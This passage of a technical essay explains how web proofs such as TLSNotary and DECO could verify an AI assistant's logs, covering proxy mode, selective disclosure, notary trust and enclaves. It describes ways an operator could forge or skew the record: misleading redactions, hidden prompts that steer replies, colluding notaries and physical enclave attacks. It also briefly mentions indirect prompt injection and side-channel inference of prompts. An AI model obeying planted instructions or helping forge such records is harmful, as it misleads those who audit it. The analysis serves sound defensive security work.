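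Newer proof systems have made the shortcut less valuable. TLSNotary uses QuickSilver in this mode too, and in its test with a fully revealed response, all the proving after the session took about 0.3 seconds. Leaving out the key derivation could save only part of that, plus some of the preparation, and the verifier would then have to rely on the format of the server's headers. Proving the key derivation seems well worth the extra time when the prover is an operator suspected of falsifying its own log.

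### The path between verifier and server

Unlike joint-key mode, proxy mode assumes that the verifier's connection really leads to the server. Xie lists this as the only difference between the two modes' trust assumptions. Since the server signs only the handshake, a prover who took control of the connection afterwards could supply the records itself, and they would pass every check. The proof of key derivation would not catch this, because the prover would be using the correct key.

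An attacker could try to redirect the connection by introducing false information into DNS, which translates domain names into numerical addresses, or BGP, which networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. TLSNotary describes this as a well-understood kind of attack that affects internet infrastructure in general.

Ernstberger and colleagues consider the premise reasonable, because BGP attacks are hard to carry out and there are ways to detect them. They suggest that the verifier use DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, and accept only domain names from a fixed list. They also suggest that a service choose the notary at random from a large pool, so that the prover doesn't know in advance which path to attack, or require signatures from several proxies around the world. ORIGO's timings include none of these measures.

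They also recommend certificate pinning, where the verifier accepts only a certificate it already knows. Luo and colleagues are more convincing on this point, noting that pinning does not stop a prover who lets the real server complete the handshake and then takes over.

The premise is necessary because the prover has the whole key, not because the verifier relays the traffic. In *Janus*, the TLS 1.3 design by Lauinger and colleagues, the verifier can also relay the traffic, but the key stays split, so the design is safe even if someone intercepts the connection. However, Janus sends much more data. In the comparison by Ernstberger and colleagues, it sent 249 MB for an exchange of 256 bytes.

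The premise's plausibility depends on where the verifier's machine is. A company that wanted to falsify its assistant's log would normally have no control over the route between an independent notary and a government website, but it might have a lot of control if the notary ran on the company's own network.

### What the server and the verifier can see

In proxy mode, the server sees the verifier's network address instead of the prover's. Many websites block data-centre addresses to keep out bots, and a notary's server is likely to have one. TLSNotary says a common workaround is to route the traffic through a home internet connection, but warns that this adds another intermediary to the path the verifier has to rely on.

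This drawback matters less for AI systems than for people proving their own bank balance. An operator's software usually runs in a data centre already, so a strict website might block it even without a notary. Model providers expect calls from data centres, since their customers' software runs there.

The verifier also always learns which server the prover contacted, because it makes the connection. In the heater case, a proxy-mode notary would know that the company had consulted a product-safety agency and which model provider it used, even if it never saw the text.

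### What proxy mode costs

TLSNotary's May 2026 tests also timed proxy mode, under the same conditions as joint-key mode:

| Connection | Joint-key mode, native program | Proxy mode, native program | Proxy mode, in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.4 s |

Most of the difference comes from the time joint-key mode spends uploading, so the gap shrinks as connections get faster. Proxy mode was 12.5 times as fast at 5 megabits per second, but only 1.8 times as fast at a gigabit per second. Longer network delays also narrow the gap. With a 200-millisecond round trip, proxy mode took 6.2 seconds, a little under half as long as joint-key mode.

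Longer responses also reduce proxy mode's advantage, from 3.6 times with a 1 KB response to 2 times with 51 KB, because the prover does about the same work in both modes to prove a partly hidden response. Long responses slow the browser version more than the native program. At 51 KB, the browser version took 7.3 seconds and the native program took 2.6, mainly because browser code cannot use the processor's built-in support for AES.

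On the cable connection, TLSNotary measured about 1.6 seconds for fully revealed responses of any length from 1 KB to 51 KB. With a single byte hidden, the time rose with length, from 1.66 seconds at 1 KB to 4.56 seconds at 51 KB. An operator willing to show a model's whole reply can therefore prove a long answer almost as quickly as a short one, and can still hide the API key in the request.

In 2025 Xie reported that Primus Labs's browser extension could prove the origin of a much larger output, a 200 KB image generated by ChatGPT, within two minutes, using proxy mode and QuickSilver. Xie also says Primus's proxy mode is up to 30 times faster than some alternatives and up to 145 times faster than others.

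For calls to AI models, proxy mode's greatest advantage may be in sending the request. The prover encrypts the request on its own, so a 20 KB prompt adds about 20 KB of traffic to the session, instead of the hundreds of megabytes it would add in joint-key mode.

TLSNotary nevertheless recommends joint-key mode when the prover is adversarial or the stakes are high, and a dispute between an insurer and an operator over a fire would meet both conditions. An operator could reserve joint-key mode for its most consequential sessions, but it would have to recognise them in advance, and the shopper's question about a space heater probably looked routine at the time.

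## Revealing part of a transcript, and what the hidden part can change

By the end of a session in either mode, the witness holds encrypted records that the prover can no longer change. Selective disclosure means revealing chosen parts of the transcript, or proving facts about them, while hiding the rest. Zhang and colleagues write a record as a series of chunks, M = (B_1, …, B_n), which a prover can use in three ways:

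- Opening: the prover shows that the i-th chunk is B_i and hides everything else.
- Redacting: the prover shows all of M except B_i.
- Proving a statement: the prover shows that B_i meets some condition and hides B_i itself.

In the paper's example, Bob has a bank statement with two accounts and a list of transactions. He can reveal only the lines with one balance, or redact the transactions and show the rest. He can also prove that a balance is above $1,000 without revealing the amount.

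### How commitments support each form

Whatever the prover reveals must match data it committed to during the session. In DECO, the encrypted record and the prover's key share serve as the commitment. AES-GCM encrypts each 16-byte block with its own piece of a random-looking stream, so the prover can easily reveal a single block. It reveals the piece for that block, C_i, and proves in zero knowledge that the session key produces it. The verifier already has the encrypted block, E_i, and computes the plaintext block, B_i = E_i ⊕ C_i, while the other blocks stay hidden.

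In the older CBC-HMAC family, an API key takes less work to hide than a date of birth. With a long random key, the prover can safely reveal SHA-256's running state just before and just after the hidden part, and prove only the one hashing step in between. If the prover did the same for a date of birth, the verifier could try every date until one matched, so the prover has to hide more of the record and prove more steps.

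TLSNotary's software has the prover commit to stretches of the decrypted text. According to TLSNotary's *Notarization*, the notary signs these commitments without seeing the text, and the prover can later open them to someone else. The prover must choose the stretches in advance and cannot later reveal only part of one, according to TLSNotary's *Commit Strategy*. By default, the software commits separately to each header and each JSON field. The notary's attestation stays the same size because a single hash covers all the commitments, but the prover's file grows by about 250 bytes per stretch. Committing separately to every byte of a 20 KB prompt would take about 5 MB. If the company in the heater case had committed only to the model's reply, then when the insurer asked weeks later, it could not prove what the prompt said.

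To prove a statement about hidden data, such as "the balance exceeds $1,000", the prover and verifier work through a circuit that tests it. *DECO Research Series #1*, a post by Hussain from the company Chainlink Labs, describes the process. The prover first commits to every input bit. Gate by gate, the two parties then turn the commitments to each gate's inputs into a commitment to its output. At the end, the prover opens only the final result, such as "true".

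TLSNotary's own software does less. It can prove that a hash matches a hidden part of the transcript, and its FAQ suggests passing that hash to a general-purpose zero-knowledge system for anything more complicated. PSE planned more flexible disclosure for the second half of 2026.

### True excerpts from the wrong place

TLSNotary points out that the mathematics stops a prover from disclosing a doctored excerpt. A genuine excerpt can still mislead, and according to the project's FAQ, trust in a proof also depends on "the validity of any redactions".

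Suppose the product-safety agency sends its notice as JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The shopper owns model H2, and the notice reads:

```
[{"model": "H2", "ref": "A7", "recall": "fire risk"}, {"model": "H3", "ref": "B4", "recall": "none"}]
```

An honest operator could hide the reference numbers and the details of the other heater:

```
[{"model": "H2", "ref": "**", "recall": "fire risk"}, {"model": "**", "ref": "**", "recall": "****"}]
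```

A dishonest operator could open only the words "recall": "none", which belong to H3. An insurer who insisted on seeing the model's name as well might get this:

```
[{"model": "H2", "ref": "*******************************************************", "recall": "none"}]
```

The notice now seems to have one entry, for H2, with a long reference number and no recall. Every visible character is genuine and in its original order. The 55 hidden characters start in H2's reference number and end in H3's, so they cover the fire warning and the boundary between the two entries.

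This works when the software treats a transcript as a plain row of bytes. vlayer's *Redaction*, a guide to web-proof software built on TLSNotary, warns about the same problem in web addresses. If the 18 characters after "/user?name=" are hidden, they could be a long name, or a short name followed by a second field, "surname". vlayer therefore accepts either a complete address or a fixed beginning, and treats whatever follows the beginning as untrusted. It allows redaction in the body of a response only in a mode it labels unsafe.

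A prover can also get the server to return text that the prover wrote. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Bob sends his bank's customer service a message containing "balance": $5000, then opens his list of messages in the same session. The bank's server sends the string back, and Bob reveals it as if it were his balance.

### Proving where the excerpt sits

Zhang and colleagues call the missing property context integrity. Prover and verifier both know the grammar of the format, so they can read any response as a tree. In the recall notice, the list is the root, each heater's entry is a branch, and name-value pairs branch off from the entries. An excerpt has context integrity if it is the full text of one branch and the verifier has approved in advance the path from the root to that branch. If the insurer demanded a complete entry from the outer list, the misleading disclosure would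 fail because the text between its outer braces spans two entries.

Proving this about a hidden response can take an enormous amount of computation. Hussain explains in *DECO Research Series #3* that the verifier doesn't know which character comes next, so the proof has to allow for every way the text could continue, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of characters.

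DECO avoids this by having the prover read the response privately, pick out a short string, and prove only that the string is part of the response and has the right form. This is enough if the name in the string occurs only once, as "05. price" does in the reply from the share-price service that Zhang and colleagues used. It would not be enough for the recall notice, because "recall" occurs in every entry and the prover could present H3's status as H2's.

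Chainlink Labs, which developed DECO into a product, has the prover show the structure of the response and hide the values. The verifier then makes sure of four things:

1. The redacted response is valid JSON.

2. Putting the hidden values back into the gaps gives exactly what the server sent. The prover proves this in zero knowledge.

3. Each gap hides a single value, such as one number or one piece of text. The prover proves this in zero knowledge too.

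4. The prover has left no value visible. A visible value would shift the numbering of the hidden ones, and the verifier might test an account number instead of a balance.

The operator's 55 hidden characters contain quotation marks that would end a value early, so the verifier would reject them because they are not a single value. Requiring a single value also prevents the deception in Hussain's example, in which a customer hides an account with a balance of −1,000,000 inside another account's number, then claims that all the balances are positive.

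This method exposes the structure of the response, which Hussain says is rarely sensitive. *Coral* (Angel, Celi and colleagues, 2025) hides the structure too. Ordinary software builds the parse tree, and the proof only has to show that the tree fits both the grammar and the committed bytes. Angel and colleagues report that a laptop can produce a proof in seconds, and that proofs are under 20 KB and take less than 70 milliseconds to check. *Coral* also handles malformed responses, which a prover could exploit in designs that assume the server sent valid JSON.

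Coral works for context-free grammars, in which the rules for each element don't depend on what surrounds it. Zhang and colleagues classify HTML, the language of web pages, as context-free, but Angel and colleagues say it isn't and that Coral can't handle it yet. If Angel and colleagues are right, an operator can safely excerpt a JSON response from a data API but has no equally general method for an ordinary web page.

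### Showing the whole response

A prover that hides nothing in the response doesn't need these methods. It can use TLSNotary's full-reveal option and hand over the key for one direction of traffic, which avoids a zero-knowledge proof that takes more work for longer text.

For a 51 KB response, revealing the full transcript saves about three seconds in both joint-key and proxy mode. The saving is less noticeable in joint-key mode, where TLSNotary measured 14.5 seconds for a session with full reveal and 17.4 seconds with one byte hidden.

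The prover gives up all privacy in that direction of traffic. The key decrypts the headers as well as the body, and response headers can include a cookie that gives access to the user's account. The key goes to whoever acted as verifier in the session, so a notary in that role could read the response instead of seeing only encrypted data.

Fully revealing a public recall notice raises no privacy concern. But a model's reply to a customer may contain personal details, so the operator would have to weigh the customer's privacy against the speed gained by revealing the whole reply. The request can seldom be fully revealed, because a single secret, such as an API key in a header, keeps the whole request on the slower path.

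### What lengths and timing give away

The honest version of the recall notice hides the status of H3 but shows that it has four characters, so anyone who knows that the agency writes either "none" or "fire risk" can tell that it is "none". Similarly, Hussain points out in *DECO Research Series #4* that a hidden bank balance with six digits must be at least $100,000.

Chainlink Labs's remedy is to pad each value to a maximum length that the two parties agree on. The prover commits to each padded value and its true length. For example, "abc" might become (abc00, 3) and "pqrs" might become (pqrs000, 4). A circuit joins the two and moves the padding to the end, which gives (abcpqrs00000, 7). The prover then shows that the joined text, without the padding, matches the server's response. The match fails if the prover misstates a length, because understating it puts real characters in the padding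 and overstating it leaves padding in the middle of the text.

Joining m values one after another takes work that grows with m². Hussain reduces this to m log m by joining them in pairs, then joining the pairs, and so on. The prover can save more work by leaving some values unpadded or revealing harmless ones, such as a date.

Padding would have hidden the suspicious length of the "reference number" in the dishonest notice, so a verifier who allows padding depends even more on the proof that each gap hides a single value. Padding doesn't hide the length of the whole response, because the verifier has the encrypted version and TLS does not conceal length.

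Language models leak more than most servers because many of them stream their replies, sending each piece as soon as it is ready. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify the topic of a user's prompt from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in the reply. They tested 28 models and often succeeded almost perfectly. SecurityWeek reports that their classifier for questions about the legality of money laundering scored over 98% for 17 of the models. *Whisper Leak* also cites earlier work that reconstructed replies from the lengths of their tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

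These attacks need only the encrypted traffic, so a notary in proxy mode could try them on an operator's customers. McDonald and Bar Or suggest adding random padding, sending several tokens at once or inserting extra packets. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure have added a field to their streamed responses. An operator could also ask for the reply in one piece, which would hide the timing of its parts but not its total length.

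### What a hidden prompt does to a proved reply

A request to a model's API usually carries the API key in a header. The body specifies the model and contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) followed by the conversation. Grigor and colleagues note that with APIs such as OpenAI's, each request resends the entire conversation.

Hiding the API key doesn't deprive the reader of the proof of anything useful, because the key tells the provider which customer to charge and the model never sees it. DECO's query templates suit this case well, because the key can be the only private value. Operators have to remember to hide it, though. vlayer's *Web proofs from javascript* says that its software redacts nothing by default, so the user has to name the header that contains the key.

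Hiding the system prompt can change how a reader interprets the rest of the transcript. Suppose the company reveals the shopper's question, the genuine notice with its fire warning, and the model's reply that the shopper can keep using the heater. The insurer would probably conclude that the model had misread the notice. But the operator may have used the hidden system prompt to tell the model that the warning applied only to heaters sold abroad, or to instruct it to reassure every customer. The proof would still be correct, because the provider did return this reply to this request, but the insurer would blame the model for a reply caused by the operator's prompt.

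Earlier turns of the conversation can have the same effect. The operator's software sends them with every request, so it could insert a message in which the shopper says a technician has already repaired the heater.

Some disclosures that are informative for a web page reveal almost nothing about a model call. In its post on the proof by Luo and colleagues, Reclaim lists the parts of a request that its system shows: the HTTP version, one connection header and the web address. A web page's address usually identifies what the user asked for, but calls to a model can all go to the same address, with the prompt in the body of the request.

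Grigor and colleagues say that selective disclosure protects both API keys and proprietary prompts "without weakening verifiability". This is true of keys, but it is true of prompts only in the narrower sense they define, in which the verifier checks that an output fits the agent's declared configuration. A reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer loses information when the prompt is hidden, and Grigor and colleagues themselves cite research on steering language models towards arbitrary outputs.

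The number of hidden bytes helps somewhat, because a gap of 50 bytes leaves little room for elaborate instructions, while a gap of 5,000 leaves plenty. The operator could also prove simple facts about the hidden text, such as that it doesn't contain the word "recall". But an instruction to reassure every customer can be written without any particular word, and no simple test can show that a prompt is fair.

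Operators have a legitimate reason to keep prompts secret, since a competitor could copy one that took months to refine. Grigor and colleagues therefore assume that verifiers may try to extract prompts, and treat privacy as a primary requirement. In DECO, the verifier supplies the template, which favours the reader but cannot work when the template is the secret.

One compromise, used in Grigor and colleagues' VET framework, is to keep the template hidden but fix it by its hash. If the company had published the hash before the shopper's question, it could not later substitute a more innocent template. In a lawsuit, it could show the text to an independent expert, who would recompute the hash and read the instructions without making them public. Until someone trustworthy reads the template, the insurer knows only that the company used the one it had declared, not whether it told the model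 to play down recalls.

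## Who has to trust the witness

Anyone who reads the heater company's log after the fire has to trust a notary they have probably never dealt with, because a web proof convinces only the party who took part in producing it. This is called a designated-verifier proof, and according to TLSNotary, every current web-proof protocol produces this kind.

The game with the two coloured balls has the same limitation. The colour-blind verifier is convinced because they know they chose the swaps at random. A film of the game would convince nobody else, since the two players could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

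### Why the proof doesn't transfer

For a web proof, the argument goes like this:

1. The witness takes part in the session, either holding a share of the key or recording the traffic.

2. A witness who colludes with the prover can help invent the session's contents. In joint-key mode, the two combine their shares and write any records they like. In proxy mode, the prover writes the records and the witness says that they came from the server.

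3. An outsider cannot distinguish the result from a real session. The handshake may be genuine, and every invented record has a valid tag.

4. The proof therefore convinces only someone who knows that the witness did not collude. The witness knows this first-hand, and everyone else has to take it on trust.

In joint-key mode, the witness and prover can collude with very little effort. The witness only has to hand over its key share before the prover commits to the records, and the finished proof would not show that the handover came early.

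Outsiders receive the notary's signed attestation instead of the proof. Kalka and Kirejczyk note that the prover can show the same signed data to many readers, but each reader "must absolutely trust the Notary". A program on a blockchain also relies on the notary, since it checks the notary's signature against a public key that its developers chose to trust.

TLSNotary separates what cryptography guarantees from what it doesn't:

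| What the reader relies on | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The notary saw only what the prover revealed | Cryptography |
| The excerpts match the data committed to in the session | Cryptography |
| The session really took place | The notary's honesty |

If the notary was dishonest, the guarantee about excerpts is worth little, because a faithful excerpt from an invented session is still invented.

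### An auditor, a regulator and the public

Suppose the insurer had arranged for an auditor to act as verifier whenever the company's assistant looked something up. In joint-key mode, the auditor could confirm that the agency's server sent the notice without trusting the company or any notary. But the auditor's software would have to be online for every lookup, since nobody could know in advance which one would matter.

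If the auditor later testified about the session in court, the judge would be relying on the auditor as a notary. The judge might still find the testimony persuasive, because both sides must cooperate to forge a session, and an insurer who wants to blame the company has no obvious reason to help it forge a favourable record. A witness whose interests oppose the operator's may therefore be more credible than a neutral stranger.

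A regulator who reads the log a year later has only the attestation, and must trust that the notary was honest when it signed and that nobody has stolen its signing key since, because a thief could sign a new attestation and backdate it. Opacity is building a network of notaries and plans to timestamp their actions, which would make backdating harder. A regulator can also investigate the notary, for example by demanding its contracts with the operator.

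Any number of people can check the same signature at any time, but members of the public can't demand the contracts. A shopper who has never heard of the notary learns only that someone with a certain key vouches for the session. TLSNotary concludes that a proof can't be publicly verifiable without requiring trust, because everyone else can check the result only if a notary takes the witness's role.

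### When the operator chooses, pays or runs the notary

If the company in the heater case also ran the notary, its attestations would be no more trustworthy than its unsigned log. The company would hold both shares of the key in joint-key mode, or control both the key and the recording in proxy mode.

Some services have run their own witnesses. *Node centralization risk*, from Zellic's audit of Reclaim Protocol, reports that a single company, CreatorOS Inc, ran all of Reclaim's nodes and could sign invalid claims. The provers are normally the service's users, so a user would need the company's help to forge a claim, whereas an AI operator that ran its own notary could forge one alone.

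Grigor and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" notary, which follows the protocol but may try to learn private data. Since they treat the host as the main adversary, their framework works only if the host doesn't control the notary.

Paying the notary is a weaker form of influence. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, and this works as long as the auditor would lose more from a scandal than from an unhappy client. A notary with thousands of customers and a reputation to protect is probably more likely to refuse an AI company a favour than one that earns most of its income from that company.

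An operator that can choose any notary can look for one willing to collude. Readers can prevent this by deciding in advance whose signatures they accept. If the insurer's policy had listed three acceptable notaries, the company would have gained nothing by colluding with a fourth.

### Several independent notaries

A reader can also require signatures from several notaries and accept the result only if enough of them agree. If each of five notaries independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is under 1%. This calculation fails if the notaries have something in common, such as an owner, a major customer or a software flaw.

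In the simplest version, each notary witnesses a separate session, which multiplies the work. By the formula in TLSNotary's FAQ, five joint-key sessions would need about 125 MB of upload, plus more for the requests and responses. The data must also stay the same from one session to the next. Opacity's *zkTLS AVS* describes a user who proves a bank balance to ten notaries in turn. After the sixth session the user buys something with a debit card, so the last four notaries report a different balance. A rule that penalises the minority would punish those four, even though all ten are honest.

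The method would suit the recall notice, which the agency probably leaves unchanged for weeks, but not the model's reply, because a model usually words its answer differently each time. Five honest notaries, each witnessing a separate call, could attest to five different replies, and perhaps to different advice about the heater.

The obvious remedy, having several notaries share the witness's role in one session, is difficult in joint-key mode. Opacity explains that the parties must derive the session keys by hashing a secret that none of them knows. This becomes extremely slow as more parties join, and the server might close the connection before they finish. TLSNotary also considers this approach not yet practical.

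*Collusion-Minimized TLS Attestation Protocol for Decentralized Applications* (Şen, Osmanoğlu and colleagues, 2026) changes existing protocols so that the prover can export the evidence from one session and a group of verifiers can then validate it jointly. The group uses a threshold signature, which is valid only if enough members contribute. The prover's work stays the same however many verifiers there are, and the prototype added only modest overhead even when many had to agree. The design would let a group vouch for a single model reply. It minimises collusion but does not eliminate it.

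### Notaries with money at stake

Some projects require notaries to deposit money ("staking") and confiscate the deposit of any notary that cheats ("slashing"). Reclaim Protocol's *Reclaim Decentralization Overview* proposes combining this with checks by several witnesses. Reclaim Protocol also describes a contract that picks the witnesses at random, so that a dishonest user can't choose an accomplice.

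Opacity combines random selection of notaries with a public log of attempts. Suppose a user has $100 in the bank and wants to prove a balance of $1 million with the help of a corrupt notary. The user must commit to the $1 million claim before the system picks a notary. If it picks an honest one, the proof fails and the log records the failure. After five failures, the system might pick the corrupt notary and the user could produce a forged proof, but anyone who reads the log can see the earlier failures and reject it. Each bank account is tied to one blockchain address, so the user can't start again under a new address.

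A forger who draws a corrupt notary on the first attempt can't be detected from the log, because it would show no failures. If a fifth of the notaries were corrupt, this would happen to one forger in five.

The scheme also fits model calls badly because an honest operator can't commit to a model's reply before asking for it, and the reply is the part a forger would want to change. Public data, such as a recall notice, is also a problem because it doesn't belong to anyone's account. For such data, Opacity proposes limiting who may submit proofs, requiring a deposit from them as well, and tolerating fewer failures.

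In a discussion of the *Decentralised Futures Proposal* on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, a commenter objected that slashing (confiscating a deposit) protects claims only up to the value of the deposit. A notary with $50,000 at stake could still profit from forging evidence in a $2 million lawsuit if the operator shared the savings.

A notary's deposit may also back other services, an arrangement called restaking. The notary could then profit from cheating all of them and lose the deposit only once. Durvasula and Roughgarden show that if attacks always cost at least 10% more than they earn, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the total stake can't lead to an eventual loss of more than 1.1%. Applying this result to notaries requires estimating what a forged session would be worth, which is hard when the notary can't read what it signs.

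Above all, the penalty depends on someone catching the notary. Under one of Opacity's rules, a notary loses its deposit if the user can prove that they, the user, knew the notary's key share before the session ended. This could deter a notary from colluding with strangers, who might report it for a reward. But an operator that paid the notary for a forgery would have a strong reason not to report it.

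### Notaries inside enclaves

An enclave is an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of what code it runs. When it starts, the processor computes a hash of the code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A reader who knows the measurement of the correct notary software can check that the enclave runs that software. (The literature calls the signed statement an attestation too. Here it is an "enclave report", to keep it apart from a notary's attestation.)

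If the notary software runs in an enclave and its signing key never leaves the enclave, the people who run the machine can't make the software sign an invented session or hand over its key share early. Opacity requires its notaries to use enclaves while its network is still growing. In principle, even an AI operator could run its own notary this way, since the enclave would prevent it from cheating.

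The enclave doesn't need access to any private data, because the notary receives only ciphertext. Instead of trusting the notary's staff, the reader has to trust the company that makes the processor and trust that the software is correct and the machine is secure.

### Enclaves that make the request themselves

An enclave can also act as the TLS client, which removes the need for a separate witness. It holds the session key, sends the request, reads the reply and signs the result. The machine's owner relays the encrypted traffic but never has the key, so they can't forge records.

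Town Crier, published in 2016, used Intel's SGX enclaves in this way to deliver data from websites to programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Users could encrypt private parts of a request, such as a password, so that only the enclave could read them. Fan Zhang, the lead author, later led the work on DECO, which was designed to need no trusted hardware.

In 2026 a company called Peer went in the opposite direction. Peer, formerly ZKP2P, lets people buy cryptocurrency with ordinary payment apps. The buyer pays the seller through an app such as Venmo, and a proof of the payment releases the seller's coins. The Zero Knowledge Podcast traces the company's path from proofs about emails to web proofs and then to enclaves. Peer now uses Nitro Enclaves, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers in its data centres. A payment check works as follows:

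1. The buyer's software fetches an enclave report and checks AWS's signature and the measurement.

2. It encrypts the buyer's login token for the payment app with the enclave's public key.

3. The enclave decrypts the token, contacts the payment app's server and reads the full response.

4. If the payment matches, the enclave signs a statement to that effect.

Peer says it moved to an enclave for speed. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?*, a reply to Peer's announcement, quotes a drop from about thirty seconds to under one. Peer also argues that the enclave improves integrity. Its previous system used a web proof in proxy mode with a single witness, and Peer alone held the signing key, so one compromised operator could have approved a payment that never happened. With the enclave, a forger would have to subvert AWS. On privacy, Peer says that nothing is stored and that the token stays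 in memory for about a second. It calls the guarantees "identical to zkTLS, with better UX".

TLSNotary, which develops the competing technology, says it is not neutral. It accepts the argument about integrity, describing the change as a move from trusting Peer to trusting AWS, which has more resources and is more accountable. But it objects to the word "identical". Under the old system, the login token went only to the payment app's server, and the witness saw ciphertext. Now the token goes to an enclave on someone else's machine, and the buyer relies on AWS's signature to know that the enclave is genuine. If an attacker gained control of AWS's signing system, buyers would encrypt their tokens to the attacker, and every check would still succeed.

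TLSNotary also doubts that buyers can check the enclave properly. A measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is trustworthy, and Peer had not yet published the source code when TLSNotary wrote. Most buyers would also rely on Peer's own app for the check. The documentation for Peer's client software, published under the old name ZKP2P, warns developers that leaking even the encrypted token is as bad as leaking the login. The service doesn't limit the token's age or how often someone submits it, so the token stays usable until the payment app ends the session.

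TLSNotary is right that the two kinds of privacy are different, even if nobody ever breaks into the enclave. It's also right that thirty seconds is an outdated figure for web proofs, because it came from an older implementation and TLSNotary's proxy mode takes under two seconds. Peer's claim about integrity still holds, and integrity matters more than privacy to someone reading an AI operator's log. The secrets at risk would mostly be the operator's own API key and prompts, which it could entrust to an enclave in its own cloud account, whereas Peer asks members of the public to hand over access to their payment accounts.

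TLSNotary suggests running the web-proof verifier inside the enclave. Peer would then keep the improvement in integrity, because only the approved code could use the signing key, and the buyer's token would leave the buyer's device only to log in. This would add a second or two to each payment.

### Cheap physical attacks

Enclaves are less secure against someone who can open the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that uses a device attached to a server's memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could buy. They used it to extract signing keys from Intel servers that had every security update, which let them sign enclave reports for code that was not running in an enclave. They also extracted secret keys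 from protected software on AMD's latest server chips.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, became public in the same year. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to how current server chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can learn from repeated ciphertexts. An older Intel design for personal computers avoided this, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

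No software update can fix the problem, because the encryption is built into the processor. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Both companies assume that whoever houses the server keeps attackers away from it. That assumption is reasonable when a bank rents machines from a large cloud company, but not when an operator wants to prove its honesty with an enclave in its own server room, because the operator is the suspected attacker.

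An enclave report doesn't show where the machine is. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the report looks the same whether the server stands in a guarded data centre or a garage. Flashbots, which runs enclave services for Ethereum, has designed a protocol that ties the report to a data centre's own hardware. Intel has proposed a simpler scheme, in which the data centre's owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to its fleet. Both schemes also require the reader to trust the owner. Intel's scheme depends on the owner keeping an accurate inventory and withdrawing its statement when it sells a machine.

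Moving the server to a guarded building does not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that needs no physical access and works on Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips. An attacker could use it to forge reports that the machine runs updated firmware when it doesn't.

Nitro is different, because AWS designs the system, owns the building and signs the report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, points out that Nitro offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. The author still considers it the clearest arrangement among the large cloud companies, because customers know that they are trusting AWS. This would probably be enough for the heater case, since a company that sells AI assistants is unlikely to persuade AWS staff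 to tamper with a server over one house fire. AWS would be harder to rely on if Amazon were a party to the dispute, or if a government wanted the data and could forbid AWS to tell anyone.

The Ritual employee also explains why adding more enclaves helps integrity but can harm privacy. If several operators run the same computation, one honest operator can reveal that the results differ, but every operator that holds the secret is another place it can leak from. This favours putting the notary in the enclave over having the enclave fetch the data. An attacker who broke into an enclave notary could help forge sessions, but would not find the operator's prompts or API key there.

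## What the server's honesty has to cover

Even a fully trustworthy witness can confirm only that certain bytes came from the server named in the certificate. DECO assumes this server is honest, which works well for a bank balance because the bank's own records determine the balance. For the log of an AI system, the servers' honesty has to cover more.

A certificate shows that its holder controls a domain name, but the holder could be the operator. The company in the heater case could register an official-sounding domain, get a valid certificate and publish its own reassuring notice there. A notary would then witness a valid session with a server the company controls. The same problem arises if a company runs its own model and logs the replies as if an outside provider had sent them. The insurer therefore has to find out who owns each server before relying on the proof.

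### Wrong, edited and planted content

If a product-safety agency mistakenly printed "no recall" next to the wrong heater, a web proof would preserve the mistake. A similar error would be serious for a blockchain program that pays out money according to a share price, because the price has to be right. It matters less for a log meant to show only that the assistant received the notice. Proof that the agency published the wrong line would even help the company, and the insurer would turn to the agency instead.

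Content that the prover can edit is a bigger problem. Encyclopedias, forums, review sites and code repositories publish text that their visitors write. An operator could change a wiki article to say that nobody has recalled the heater, fetch the article in front of a notary, and undo the change a minute later. The bank customer who used his own message to customer service to get a false balance did something similar on a site that looks much harder to edit. A certificate covers a whole domain, so it can't distinguish an agency's notices from the comments underneath them.

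If the operator reveals the address, a reader can reduce this risk by accepting only addresses where the site's own staff write the content. On a wiki, the reader can also look up who changed the article and when.

Other people can plant text too. *TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that service providers are honest, so it doesn't address indirect prompt injection, in which a page or document contains instructions aimed at the AI system that reads it. Proof of where such a page came from doesn't make it safe to read, but it can help after an incident by showing that the instructions came from the site. The AI system's operator could then argue that it was a victim, unless it could have planted the instructions there itself.

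### Whether other visitors get the same page

A web proof covers one reply to one request. The server may answer differently depending on the visitor's account, cookies, language, location or software. For example, a safety agency might show a notice only to visitors from the countries where the product was on sale.

Websites can often recognise an AI agent because its software identifies itself in a request header or connects from a data centre. A site that wants to keep bots out may send the agent an error page or a shortened version of the page. A malicious site could send it instructions that human visitors don't see. In all these cases, the log can be accurate even though the insurer sees something else when opening the same address in a browser.

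The notary can also affect which version of a page the server sends. In proxy mode, requests come from the notary's address, so a company in Canada that uses a notary in Germany may get the German page. Joint-key mode avoids this, unless the server recognises the session by its timing.

An operator can exploit these differences without forging anything, for example by requesting an outdated version of the notice or the version for another country. A reader can guard against this by asking to see the whole request except for passwords and keys. Fetching the page from several places also shows whether it varies, but only at the time of the check, so an insurer who does this weeks after the fire learns little about what the site sent that day.

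### A model's name is the provider's word

A reply from a model's API usually has a field with the model's name. A web proof can show that the provider sent this field, but the provider's software can put any name in it. Grigor and colleagues' framework for AI agents likewise assumes that APIs behave as specified.

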